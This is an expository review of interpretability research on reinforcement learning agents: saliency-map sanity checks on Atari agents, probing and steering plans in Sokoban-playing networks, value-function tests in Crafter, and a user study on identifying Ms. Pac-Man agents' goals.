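In the 2022 journal version of their benchmark, Huber and colleagues applied the weight test to DQN agents for Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout, using 1,000 states per game. All five saliency methods they tested work by distorting parts of the screen. Let I be the original screen, I′ the distorted one, and q(I, a) the Q-value of action a.

Occlusion sensitivity covers a small square with a single colour. For the action a that the map is meant to explain, every pixel in the square gets the saliency

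S = 1 − q(I′, a)

This ranks pixels in the same order as the fall in the Q-value, q(I, a) − q(I′, a), because the two formulas differ only by a constant.

Noise sensitivity blurs a small circle and adds up the squared changes over all actions:

S = ½ · sum over actions b of [q(I, b) − q(I′, b)]²

SARFA (specific and relevant feature attribution) first turns the Q-values into probabilities:

P(I, a) = exp(q(I, a)) / sum over actions b of exp(q(I, b))

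It then combines two quantities:

Δp = P(I, a) − P(I′, a)
K = 1 / (1 + D)
S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

Δp is the fall in the chosen action's probability. D, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the relative probabilities of the other actions changed. If the chosen action falls from 0.7 to 0.3 and the other actions keep their proportions, then D = 0, K = 1 and S = 0.57. If D = 1 instead, S drops to 0.44, because the alteration also changed the relative preferences among the other actions.

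Suppose that covering part of the screen lowers every Q-value by 10. Occlusion sensitivity measures the whole drop, but the probabilities do not change, so SARFA gives 0. SARFA therefore does not highlight anything that makes the position better or worse without affecting the choice. Huber and colleagues found that the other methods often highlighted the displayed score in Pac-Man, but none of the SARFA maps they inspected did.

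The remaining methods hide many parts of the screen at once. RISE applies random masks and averages them, giving more weight to masks that leave the Q-value high. LIME divides the screen into regions of similar pixels, hides random combinations of them, and fits a linear model that predicts the output based on which regions are visible. Huber and colleagues tried LIME with three ways of dividing the screen.

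They first checked their similarity measures on pairs of random maps, which scored between 0.009 and 0.037 on average. They also compared each new map with both the original and its negative, and kept the higher similarity so that a reversal of sign alone would not count as a change.

Most of the methods depended on the learned weights about as much as the best gradient methods for classifiers do. LIME's maps kept a high HOG similarity, probably for the harmless reason that LIME divides a given screen into the same regions whatever the weights are, so the borders between regions stay in the same places.

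### Why noise sensitivity missed the output layer

Noise sensitivity was the clear exception. Randomizing the output layer changed its maps little, even though that layer turns the network's internal activity into preferences between actions.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose that the network has two hidden units, that the Q-value of left equals the first unit's activity, and that the Q-value of right equals the second's. Blurring region A lowers the first unit by 3, and blurring region B lowers the second by 1. If we now swap the output weights, the first unit determines right and the second determines left:

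| Method | Region A, original | Region B, original | Region A, swapped | Region B, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise sensitivity | 4.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Drop in the Q-value of left | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The swap reverses which region matters for going left, but the noise-sensitivity map stays the same. Random output weights have a similar effect on average. If there are n actions and the weights are independent with mean 0 and variance σ², then

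average S = ½ · n · σ² · (sum of squared changes in the hidden units)

The map then mainly shows where blurring disturbs the hidden units, not how the disturbance affects the choice.

Huber and colleagues tested two changes to the method. Covering the circles with black instead of blurring them made little difference. Replacing the formula with the one from occlusion sensitivity, which considers only the chosen action, greatly increased the dependence on the output layer. They conclude that the original formula measures a general disturbance of the outputs. The new formula also keeps the sign of the change instead of squaring it, which could account for part of the increase. Testing a formula that squares the change for the chosen action alone would separate the two effects.

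A saliency method can reasonably use all the outputs. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) makes the possible labels of an image compete for each pixel, which allows two methods that had failed the weight test to pass it. Comparing the outputs preserves information about the choice that is lost when their squared changes are added up.

### Revealing the screen in order of importance

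A saliency map that depends on the weights may still highlight the wrong pixels. Deletion and insertion tests check for this, and *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes them as following the same path in opposite directions. A deletion test first hides the pixels the map ranks as most important and measures how quickly the output falls. An insertion test starts with a fully masked image and reveals those pixels first. Huber and colleagues used only insertion because they considered deletion too similar to how their saliency methods work.

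At each step they revealed 84 of the screen's 7,056 pixels and recorded the agent's output. The score is the area under the output curve, which is larger if the output rises early. For example, if one map produces outputs of 0, 8, 9, 10 and 10, and another produces 0, 1, 2, 9 and 10, the average heights of their curves are 7.4 and 4.4. The first map scores higher because it ranks the influential pixels earlier.

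They ran the test once with the Q-value, which mostly reflects the position, and once with the advantage. They divided each Q-value by its value on the original screen, so that the curve always ends at 1, and defined the advantage as

A(I, a) = q(I, a) − average of q(I, b) over all actions b

With Q-values of 51, 50 and 49, the best action has an advantage of 1. The usual definition of advantage subtracts the state-value instead. For an agent that always takes the best action, the state-value equals the highest Q-value, so the chosen action's advantage would always be 0.

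### Random maps as competitors

A random map also produces a rising curve, since it eventually reveals the whole screen. Huber and colleagues therefore scored random maps alongside the real ones. The table gives the advantage scores, with the best of the three LIME variants in each row:

| Game and mask | Occlusion | Noise sensitivity | SARFA | RISE | LIME | Random maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
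| Pac-Man, black | 1.23 | 0.15 | 1.70 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Breakout, black | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| Frostbite, black | 0.59 | 0.20 | 1.22 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Space Invaders, black | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Pac-Man, random noise | −0.52 | −0.03 | −0.74 | −0.01 | −0.36 | −0.22 |
| Breakout, random noise | −0.42 | −1.52 | −0.92 | 0.85 | −0.05 | −0.76 |
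| Frostbite, random noise | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Space Invaders, random noise | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

With a black mask on Pac-Man, SARFA scored 1.7 and random maps scored 0.06, so SARFA clearly found pixels that matter to the choice. With a random-noise mask on Frostbite and Space Invaders, random maps beat every method. Noise sensitivity beat random maps in Pac-Man (0.15 to 0.06) but not in Space Invaders (0.83 to 0.89). Without the random maps for comparison, its Space Invaders score would look far better than its Pac-Man score.

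Where the random maps won, they won narrowly. In Frostbite they led by only 0.02, and their scores had a standard deviation of 1.2 over 1,000 states, which gives a standard error of about 0.04. In Space Invaders they also led by 0.02, with a standard error of about 0.13. Comparing the methods state by state might be more precise, but on these figures no method did detectably better than chance.

This is still a poor result, because the real methods had an advantage. Huber and colleagues had tried 4,918 combinations of settings and chosen among them using the insertion test itself, on ten states that appear to come from Pac-Man. They also excluded settings that took more than three seconds per map, so the table does not show the best that each method can do. Occlusion sensitivity, for example, scored best with single-pixel patches, but these took 11 seconds, so the comparison used 2 × 2 patches.

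### Matching the mask to the test

The settings chosen for occlusion sensitivity and SARFA both used black masks. Huber and colleagues suspected that this explained their poor scores in the random-noise test, so they ran it again with grey patches for occlusion sensitivity and blurred circles for SARFA:

| Game and output | Occlusion, black | Occlusion, grey | SARFA, black | SARFA, blur | Random maps |
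|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, Q-value | 0.54 | 2.98 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Pac-Man, advantage | −0.52 | 0.44 | −0.74 | 1.12 | −0.22 |
| Frostbite, Q-value | 0.56 | 3.54 | 0.73 | 1.13 | 0.88 |
| Frostbite, advantage | 0.31 | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| Space Invaders, Q-value | −0.70 | 0.07 | −0.80 | −0.75 | −1.10 |
| Space Invaders, advantage | 0.76 | 1.04 | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.89 |

Both methods now beat random maps in all six rows, although the lead on advantage in Space Invaders is still within the margin of error. Breakout did not follow the pattern. LIME did best there on most measures, and scores varied most between states.

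Despite this improvement, grey occlusion scored only 0.32 for the Q-value in Pac-Man when the test used a black mask, compared with 3.08 for black occlusion and 0.53 for random maps. The same method can therefore rank best or score worse than chance on the same agent, depending on the colours used for the occlusion and for the test's mask.

The black background probably explains much of this. Covering a black area with black changes nothing, so black occlusion gives the background no importance. This is harmless if the test starts from a black screen, because revealing the background changes nothing there either. If the test starts from random noise, revealing the background removes much of the clutter, but the test reveals it last because the map ranks it lowest. Grey patches do change the background, so a map made with them can show the agent's sensitivity to clutter there.

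Matching the masks makes the test less independent of the method. If black patches produce the map and a black screen tests it, both measure the response to the same kind of damage, which is close to the reason Huber and colleagues gave for rejecting deletion. They claim only that each combination answers a narrower question, not that matching identifies the true explanation. SARFA with black masks, for example, shows which objects' presence mattered for the choice of action, because blacking out an object in these games effectively deletes it.

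### Objections to the weight test

Passing the weight test does not show that a map is right. For example, a method could use the network's weights to seed a random picture, which would change completely whenever the weights did but explain nothing. Sarpong and Commey therefore call the test necessary but not sufficient. The Atari results support them, since black occlusion depended on the weights but still did worse than random maps on some insertion tests.

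Noise also distorts comparisons between methods that pass. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, prove that uninformative noise can achieve an almost perfect result when SSIM measures the similarity. One factor in SSIM is

(2 · covariance + C) / (variance of map 1 + variance of map 2 + C)

where C is a small constant. With no covariance, variances of 0.05 and C = 0.0009, this factor is 0.009, and a low similarity counts as success. In their experiments with image classifiers, guided backpropagation did badly on the weight test but clearly beat gradient methods when they covered parts of the image. The noisiness of gradient maps could explain part of that disagreement.

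A correct map may also change little when only the upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no change to the upper layers can make the lake affect the output. Strongly active units in the lower layers also tend to contribute most to the layers above, even when those layers are random. Binder and colleagues prove that if one of two equally large groups of units is at least ten times as active as the other, the chance that the weaker group contributes more after randomisation is about 3% or less. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry activity past a layer unchanged. In one such network, randomising a late layer barely altered the outputs, so a faithful map should barely have changed either.

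Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether the weights affect a map at all, but should not be used to rank methods. Huber and colleagues' finding about noise sensitivity is better supported than a ranking, because they changed one formula and kept the agents and screens the same. Even so, a noisier formula would also have seemed more sensitive to the weights.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to fix the test in two ways. One version averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image to remove much of the noise before the comparison, and randomises the layers from the input upwards. This version narrowed the largest gap in SSIM between methods from 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another, and gradient methods lost the most.

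The other version does not compare maps pixel by pixel. It measures how much more disordered the map becomes when the whole network is random:

score = (entropy after − entropy before) / entropy before

The entropy is calculated from a histogram of the map's values, so a rise from 2.0 to 2.4 gives a score of 0.2. A random map has about the same entropy before and after, so it should score about 0, although it does very well in the original test.

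This version placed guided backpropagation above gradient methods, reversing the original verdict. Random maps usually ranked lower than in the original test, but GradCAM and two other methods sometimes did slightly worse. Hedström and colleagues also scored the tests' reliability from 0 to 1, based on whether their results stayed stable under small disturbances and changed under large ones. One of the new versions came first in all 16 comparisons, though not always by a significant margin, and no score exceeded 0.74. The maps from every saliency method they tried changed to some degree when the weights did, so all the methods would pass a test that only checks whether the maps change.

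Whether a saliency method passes a randomisation test can still depend on the similarity measure. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), one method's maps from before and after randomising the last three layers of an image classifier had a rank correlation of about 1.00 and a HOG similarity of about 0.99, but an SSIM of only 0.45 to 0.56. In *qZACH-ViT*, RISE maps had a cosine similarity close to 1 after full randomisation, although their ranking of image patches deteriorated. The similarity probably stayed high because RISE averages masks, which produces a smooth, almost uniform map for any network whose output hardly varies from mask to mask.

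The result of this check also depends on the task. If an image contains a single object on a plain background, a trained and a random network may both respond mainly to that object, and similar maps would be correct. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) avoids this problem by using images with two objects, only one of which determines the label. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed on these images. Atari screens, with a few bright objects on black, resemble the single-object images. A fairer test would include objects that are equally visible but irrelevant, such as a second ball that gives no reward.

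### Screens the agent has never seen

The insertion test has a different weakness, since a half-masked screen, like other distorted images, never occurs in the game. Huber and colleagues found that their agents sometimes gave a fully masked screen a higher value than the real one. This ruined one way of normalising the curves, in which every curve starts at 0 and ends at 1:

(output − output when fully masked) / (original output − output when fully masked)

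If the original output is 5 and the fully masked output is 8, a step that raises the output to 9 gets a score of −0.33, so the curve is upside down. If the two reference outputs are almost equal, the score can be very large. With this formula, the standard deviation of the advantage scores reached 165, compared with at most 1.4 without normalisation.

The highest Q-value scores call for similar caution. Each curve ends at 1, so if the area is the curve's average height, black occlusion's score of 3.08 in Pac-Man means that partly revealed screens had, on average, about three times the value of the real screen. This could make sense if the map reveals food first and ghosts last, since a maze without ghosts is safer. But the high values could also be an arbitrary response to strange input, and the score does not distinguish between these explanations.

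Binder and colleagues acknowledge that covering parts of an image makes it partly implausible, but they consider a network with randomised weights mostly implausible. They filled the covered areas from a blurred copy of the image to keep the result closer to a natural image. Another measure, μ-Fidelity, hides a fixed share of the pixels, chosen at random, and leaves most of the image intact.

Since the two tests have different weaknesses, some recent work uses both. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026), which presents a saliency method for image classifiers, reports insertion and deletion scores together with the weight test, on the grounds that a method can get good insertion and deletion scores while being largely independent of the network. For Atari agents, researchers could also make the insertion test more realistic by using an editable version of the game to add whole objects, rather than uncovering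 pixels, in the order of importance given by the saliency map. Every screen would then be one the game could draw.

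## Sokoban agents: controls for claims about planning

A heatmap marks what matters on the current screen, so it cannot show whether an agent has planned its next twenty moves. Anyone who claims that an agent plans has to find the plan inside the network and show that the agent follows it. Researchers have gone furthest with this in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 grid with walls. The player cannot pull boxes, so a single move, such as pushing a box into a corner, can make the level unsolvable.

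They study the DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), a network that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. The usual version has three layers, each with a memory of 32 channels, and every channel is a grid that matches the board square by square. Before each move, the network runs through its three layers three times, and each run is called a tick. Researchers train it with IMPALA, the actor-critic method from the Pong experiments, without giving it a planning procedure or a model of the game's rules.

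The first evidence of planning came from behaviour. The DRC plays about as well as agents with built-in planners, and it solves more levels if it has to wait before moving. During these "thinking steps" the board stays the same while the network's memory keeps changing. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports that six thinking steps raised the success rate by 4.7%. It also reports that the agent often walks in a circle early in a level, although every step reduces its reward. Six forced thinking steps removed about 75% of these circles, which suggests that the agent circles to gain computing time.

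A large set of learned reflexes, such as never pushing a box into a corner, could produce the same behaviour. At the start of a level, the network's memory contains nothing about that level, and its convolutions pass information mainly between neighbouring squares. Waiting might help simply because it gives information about distant walls and boxes time to spread.

### Reading future moves from the memory

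Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result. They guessed that the DRC would store such a plan square by square, and defined two concepts for each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each concept has the value "never" if the event does not happen again in the episode. The correct values depend on the rest of the episode, so a network that represents them is predicting its own behaviour.

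To look for these concepts they used probes, small classifiers that read a concept from a network's internal activity. The smallest probe takes the 32 memory values at one square and scores the five possible answers, which requires only 160 weights. Since the answer for most squares is "never", Bush and colleagues measured success with

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

averaged over the five answers. For "left", precision is the share of the probe's "left" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of true "left" squares that it finds. If 90% of squares were "never", a probe that always answered "never" would be 90% accurate but would have an average F1 of only 0.19.

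As a control, they trained the same kinds of probe on the board itself. If a probe can work out the future from the board, its success says nothing about the network. These averages come from the scores they list for each answer:

| Concept | Area the probe reads | Probe on memory (range over layers) | Probe on the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's direction | 1 square | 0.80–0.86 | 0.23 |
| Agent's direction | 3 × 3 squares | 0.88–0.90 | 0.46 |
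| Box's direction | 1 square | 0.87–0.93 | 0.25 |
| Box's direction | 3 × 3 squares | 0.94–0.95 | 0.52 |

*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) lists the Sokoban findings as criteria, including that probes should substantially exceed "an appropriate baseline". The board probes are a rather easy baseline to beat because they use at most nine squares as input, while the memory at a single square can contain information from the whole board. A DRC with random weights would also mix information across the board, so a stricter control would use an untrained network's memory to predict the trained agent's moves.

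Bush and colleagues probed the network every million steps early in training, and the scores rose quickly. But each probe had to predict the moves of the agent at that stage of training, and an unskilled agent may be harder to predict. Some of the rise could therefore reflect more orderly play.

Researchers can also reject a hypothesis by comparing probes of the network's memory with probes of the board. Bush and colleagues tested whether the network stores a list of future actions, such as "left in three steps' time". Probes with 10,240 weights, which read a layer's entire memory, predicted these actions only slightly better than probes of the board did. The network seems to store its plan as a map of the board rather than as a list of moves.

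### How the decoded plan changes

When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait for five steps, the probes' F1 scores rose over the 15 ticks as the decoded plan came to match what the agent later did. The decoded routes, drawn as arrows on the board, grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, several at a time. In some examples, a longer route replaced an initial short one because the short one would have blocked a corridor. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, the agent found another route in all five examples they show. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, it switched to the shortcut in three of five. These are selected examples on hand-made levels, so they illustrate the process but don't measure how often it works.

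A more systematic test used levels with a box beside a target at the entrance to a corridor. Pushing that box straight onto the target earns an immediate reward but cuts off another box at the far end. The agent needed more thinking steps to solve at least half of the levels when the corridor was longer: none at length 2, one at length 6, two at length 10 and three at length 14. A fixed reflex would not produce this pattern. But a simple signal spreading from the far end would also take longer to arrive in a longer corridor, so the timing is not enough to determine what the network computes.

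Taufeeque and colleagues compared steps where the agent was circling with other steps at the same point in an episode. The decoded plan's F1 improved by 0.96 percentage points per step during circles and by 0.60 otherwise. Matching by time rules out time as the cause, but plans were also worse at the start of a circle, with an F1 of 51% compared with 68%, and a worse plan has more room to improve. Matching on plan quality as well would rule out this explanation.

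### Steering the agent with real and random directions

If the decoded plan drives behaviour, changing it should change what the agent does. A probe has a set of 32 weights, w, for each answer. Bush and colleagues added these weights to the memory g at a chosen square:

g′ = g + w

This makes the probe more likely to give that answer, and it should also make the network act as if that answer were true, provided the network uses the same encoding as the probe.

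The researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long path, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally takes the short option. They added "never" to the squares of the short route and the appropriate direction to the first square of the long one. An edit counted as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

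An edit might work just because it disrupts the network's activity along the short route. Bush and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with the weights of untrained, randomly initialised probes, scaled to about the same size. They used five trained and five random probes in each condition:

| Edit | Layer | Trained probes | Random probes | Standard deviation, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
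| Agent's path | 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 32.7 |
| Agent's path | 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 36.8 |
| Agent's path | 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 37.9 |
| Box's route | 1 | 56.2% | 31.5% | 13.9 |
| Box's route | 2 | 72.7% | 30.9% | 25.8 |
| Box's route | 3 | 80.6% | 4.1% | 5.4 |

Without the random-direction control, the 56.2% in the first layer would look like a moderately successful edit of the box plan, although meaningless edits achieved more than half as much. The random results also varied widely. For five success rates to have a mean of 27.8% and a standard deviation of 37.9 points, at least one must be about 69% or higher. A researcher who had tried only that direction might have concluded that the probe's direction was nothing special, while trying only a direction that failed would have made the control seem unnecessary. Even with five directions, the standard error of that mean is 37.9 / √5, or 17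 points. The gap of 71 points is far larger, but testing more random directions would have taken little extra work.

A random edit of the same size as the probe's edit can still differ from it in other ways. A trained probe's weights probably lie along directions in which the memory normally varies, while many random directions may have little effect on the layers that read the memory. Adding the code for the wrong direction of movement, or the right code at an irrelevant square, would be a stricter control.

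Another experiment makes disruption an unlikely explanation. Bush and colleagues took 200 corridor levels that the agent never solved without thinking steps, and edited its memory to include a step into the corridor or a push that cleared the entrance. With suitable settings, these edits let the agent solve many of the levels immediately. Damage rarely makes an agent solve a puzzle, though it can easily cause a detour. However, editing the box plan in the second layer did no better than editing in random directions.

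### Accurate probes with little effect

Taufeeque and colleagues tested similar probes on the hard levels of a standard collection instead of hand-made ones. They edited the memory h by the smallest amount that raises a probe's score to a chosen level α:

h′ = h + p · max(0, α − h·p) / (p·p)

where p is the probe's weights. For direction probes they also set the scores of the other answers to zero. The average causal effect is the share of edits after which the agent acts as the edit specifies. For the best-case effect, they tried all three alternatives in each situation and counted a success if at least one worked without getting a box stuck. The last column of the table shows what three independent tries would achieve at the average rate, 1 − (1 − average)³.

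| Concept | F1 | Average causal effect | Best-case effect | Three independent tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box's direction | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% | 87.0% |
| Agent's direction | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% | 19.8% |
| Next box to move | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% | 15.6% |
| Next target to fill | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% | 13.2% |

The probe for the next box was only 12 points less accurate than the probe for the box's direction, but its average effect was one-ninth as large. Taufeeque and colleagues introduced the best-case measure because the agent seemed to resist edits that would trap a box. The figures are compatible with that idea but do not support it, because three chances would give similar figures even without such resistance.

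A probe can be accurate even if using it to edit the network doesn't change the agent's behaviour. Suppose a tiny network has two units that are both −1 when the agent is about to go left and +1 when it is about to go right, but only the first unit controls the move. A probe that weights them 0.2 and 0.8 reads the direction perfectly. If both units are −1, the smallest edit that raises the probe's reading to +1 changes them to about −0.41 and 1.35. The probe now reads "right", but the first unit is still negative, so the agent goes left. An accurate probe therefore shows that the information is present, but researchers have to change that information and see the behaviour follow to show that the network uses it.

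*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes a similar case in language models. A probe predicted which animal a model would name in the next sentence of a story. The researchers then replaced the model's activity at the probed position, in every layer, with activity from a different story. The feature the probe had found seemed to lack the causal effect that planning would require, so they concluded that planning was unlikely in this case.

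A failed edit also doesn't show that the network ignores the concept. Bush and colleagues redirected the agent's path in up to 98.8% of their levels, but the corresponding average effect here was 7.1%. In their levels the agent walked freely, but on the standard levels it is often pushing a box, when its own path matters less than the box's. The probes may also have missed part of how the network represents the concept, a possibility that later work on the same network supports.

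### The algorithm behind the plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, dispensed with probes and inspected all 96 memory channels by hand. They classified 59 as path channels, which hold future movements. High activity at a square in a "box right" channel means that the agent will push a box right from there. By examining the weights between channels, they worked out how the network builds a plan:

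1. The input layers activate path channels next to the boxes, the targets and the agent.
2. Other weights extend each path one square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. They favour straight lines over turns.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity, which stops the extension.
4. Negative activity spreads back along a failed path and erases it, so that an alternative can grow.
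5. Where two directions compete at a square, the stronger suppresses the weaker.
6. Separate channels pick out the next action from the finished path.

Some path channels hold moves for the next ten steps or so, and others hold later ones. This lets the network store two pushes in different directions from the same square.

To measure how much the agent depends on path channels, Taufeeque and colleagues erased the information those channels had stored from earlier steps and let the network recompute it from the current board. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Because there are more path channels than other channels, they also erased a random 37 of the path channels, which reduced it by 41.3%. The number of channels therefore explains only part of the difference. The agent still solved some levels without any stored path,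 presumably by rebuilding its plan at every step.

Directly editing channels changed the agent's action in 86.3% of cases for box movements and 53.2% for agent movements. The best-case figures for the earlier probes were 82.5% and 20.7%. The paper concludes that probes find a representation that is predictive but not causal. That conclusion is too strong for box movements, where the margins of error overlap, but the channels for agent movements clearly influenced the action more than the probe had shown.

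Other tests target individual steps of the algorithm. On 512 levels, the researchers made the negative activity next to a fading path positive. The path then failed to fade in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones, where competition between directions also erases paths. According to the account, the network fails on large boards because activity fades as a path gets longer. Multiplying the relevant weights by 1.2 let the network solve zigzag levels up to 25 × 25, whereas the original failed at 16 × 16. Using an explanation to repair a network is a much harder test of it than checking that it fits the network's behaviour.

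The account leaves twenty-one channels without a clear meaning, and it does not explain how the agent switches between boxes or why moving an obstacle slightly sometimes changes the chosen route for no good reason. Automatic labelling found similar channels and weights in four networks trained from other seeds, but its F1 against the hand labels for box and agent channels was only 73.7%.

It is also unclear whether the agent searches, in the sense of comparing plans by their predicted outcomes. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues tentatively concluded that it does not, because they could not find a value for each plan. In the later account, paths compete, but the agent does not measure their length. In one Sokoban level, the researchers edited the agent's memory so that a 13-square route and a 7-square route each lacked two squares, and the agent took the longer one. Short routes normally win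 because they connect first. The agent forms plans, discards impossible ones and acts on the result, which comes close to Bush and colleagues' definition of planning, but it does not work out which plan is shortest.

### Other networks and games

The DRC is unusually convenient for this research because its memory has the same layout as the board. Sokoban also suits a search from both ends, since the boxes and targets are obvious places to start. A fully connected network that controls a walking robot has neither advantage.

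Bush and colleagues found similar evidence in a DRC with one layer and nine ticks, and in one with nine layers and a single tick. They also studied a ResNet, a convolutional network with no memory between steps. Probes for box movements became more accurate up to about the tenth layer, so successive layers may play a similar role to successive ticks. Edits again worked best in a layer where the probes were less accurate, in this case the first. Taufeeque and colleagues also report a causal plan representation in a ResNet. The result therefore does not depend on recurrence, but all of these networks are convolutional and play on grids. Outside Sokoban, Bush and colleagues report only preliminary probe results from a small version of Pac-Man.

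### World models in a value function

Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, looked for a related ability in a PPO agent that plays Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. They changed only one or two items in a game state and compared the critic's value estimates. An agent needs an iron pickaxe to collect a diamond, so a state with both should have a higher value than one with only the diamond, only the pickaxe or neither. The critic ranked the state with both highest in 95.6% of cases. It valued a ripe plant above an unripe one in 99.3% of cases.

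Random value estimates would pass the diamond test 25% of the time and the plant test 50% of the time, so the critic has clearly learned something. Naderi and colleagues also excluded states in which the agent had the materials to make the missing pickaxe, which would have blurred the comparison. But the diamond test does not require the critic to know the rule. Suppose that it starts from a value of 5 and adds 1 for a diamond and 1 for a pickaxe, whatever else is present. The four states then have values of 7, 6, 6 and 5, and the critic passes. A better measure is

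V(both) − V(diamond only) − V(pickaxe only) + V(neither)

which is 0 for this critic and positive for one that values the combination. In this agent, extra items usually lowered the value, which makes the simple sum less plausible, but the reported success rate does not test it. Their test for water does compare differences. Nearby water should add the most value when the agent is both thirsty and in poor health, and it did in 82.3% of cases.

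Naderi and colleagues repeated the diamond, iron and plant tests throughout training, and the success rates rose as the agent learned to collect each item. This resembles Bush and colleagues' early probes, but the tests have no counterpart to the random directions because they change the game state, not the network's activity. The tests also examine only the critic, which can disagree with the policy, as it did over the end wall in CoinRun. To connect the Crafter agent's value estimates with its behaviour, researchers could make the same changes to the game and record whether the agent heads for the diamond only when it has the pickaxe.

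## User tests: whether explanations help people understand an agent

Even when edits to a network show that an explanation of it is correct, as they did for the Sokoban agent's path channels, only a test with people can show whether the explanation helps them understand the agent better. Such tests are fairly rare. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 74 papers on explaining reinforcement learning agents, of which only 16 included a user study.

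People's answers are hard to mark because policies, unlike the labelled images in a classifier's test set, do not come with correct explanations. Many researchers have therefore asked people to predict the agent's next action, which they can check by running the agent. Towers and colleagues object that people can learn little about an agent's goal from a single action, because the agent learns to maximise its reward over a whole episode. They trained several agents in the same game with different rewards, then asked people which goal a given agent was pursuing. They knew the right answer because they had chosen the rewards.

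### Naming the agent's goal

The game was Ms. Pac-Man, and each of four DQN agents had its own goal:

- **Eat dots:** 1 point for each dot.
- **Eat energy pills and ghosts:** 1 point for each pill and each ghost.
- **Survive:** 0.5 points for every time step.
- **Lose a life:** −0.5 points for every time step, so the agent does best by dying quickly.

One hundred people each answered 16 questions, four for each of four explanation methods. Each question showed a game screen with an explanation of what the agent would do there, and the participant picked one of the four goals. The first method showed a video of the agent in a similar situation during training. The second described the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps, in words and a chart. The third stated the agent's next action in a sentence, and the fourth showed a SARFA saliency map.

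Guessing gives 25% accuracy, so the table also shows the fraction of the possible improvement over guessing that each method achieved, (accuracy − 25) / (100 − 25). Participants rated their understanding from 1 to 5.

| Explanation | Accuracy | Corrected for chance | Self-rated understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training video | 53.0% | 37% | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards | 34.9% | 13% | 3.01 |
| Next action | 28.7% | 5% | 3.50 |
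| SARFA map | 22.5% | −3% | 3.23 |

Small differences from 25% mean little in a test with few answers. If 100 people each guess one of four goals at random, the expected number of correct answers is 25 and the standard deviation is √(100 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 4.3. Thirty correct answers are 1.2 standard deviations above chance, and guessing would produce at least that many about 15% of the time. With 400 answers, the same 30% would be 2.3 standard deviations above chance.

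Towers and colleagues collected 400 answers per method, 100 for each goal. Neither the next-action sentences nor the saliency maps did detectably better than guessing. The expected rewards did better than guessing, but mainly because of one goal. Participants who saw them identified the agent whose goal was to lose a life 50.5% of the time, and the other three about 30% of the time. Only that agent had negative rewards, so participants could identify it from the minus sign alone.

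Accuracy on a single goal can also mislead when people favour one answer. Someone who always answers "survive" gets every question about that goal right but scores 25% overall, the same as chance. With the next-action sentences, participants identified the surviving agent 46.5% of the time, but they also chose "survive" for about 32.5% of the other agents. They therefore chose "survive" about 14 percentage points more often for the surviving agent than for the others, a smaller difference than the 21.5 points between 46.5% and chance.

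The training video was the only method that beat guessing for every goal. Even so, more people thought the dot-eating agent was pursuing pills and ghosts (46) than dots (41), perhaps because an agent clearing the maze eats pills on the way. The study had no group that watched ordinary footage of the agent. Since the best explanation was a recording of the agent playing, randomly chosen clips might have worked just as well.

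SARFA did poorly even though its maps easily beat random ones in the insertion test on Pac-Man with a black mask. That test used a different agent, but the results would be compatible even for the same agent, because a map can correctly show which pixels affect the next move without showing the agent's goal. For all four goals, the answer that participants chose most often after seeing a SARFA map was wrong. Towers and colleagues suggest that the objects people consider important for a given goal differ from those that matter to the network.

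Participants were poor judges of their own understanding. They were confident or very confident in 220 of their 400 answers about next-action sentences, but only 28% of those answers were right. They rated these sentences almost as highly as the videos, which led to nearly twice as many correct answers. They rated the expected rewards lowest, although these came second in accuracy, so a satisfaction survey would have ranked the methods in the wrong order. Higher confidence went with higher accuracy only for the videos, where accuracy rose from 31% for "unconfident" answers to 60% for "very confident" ones.

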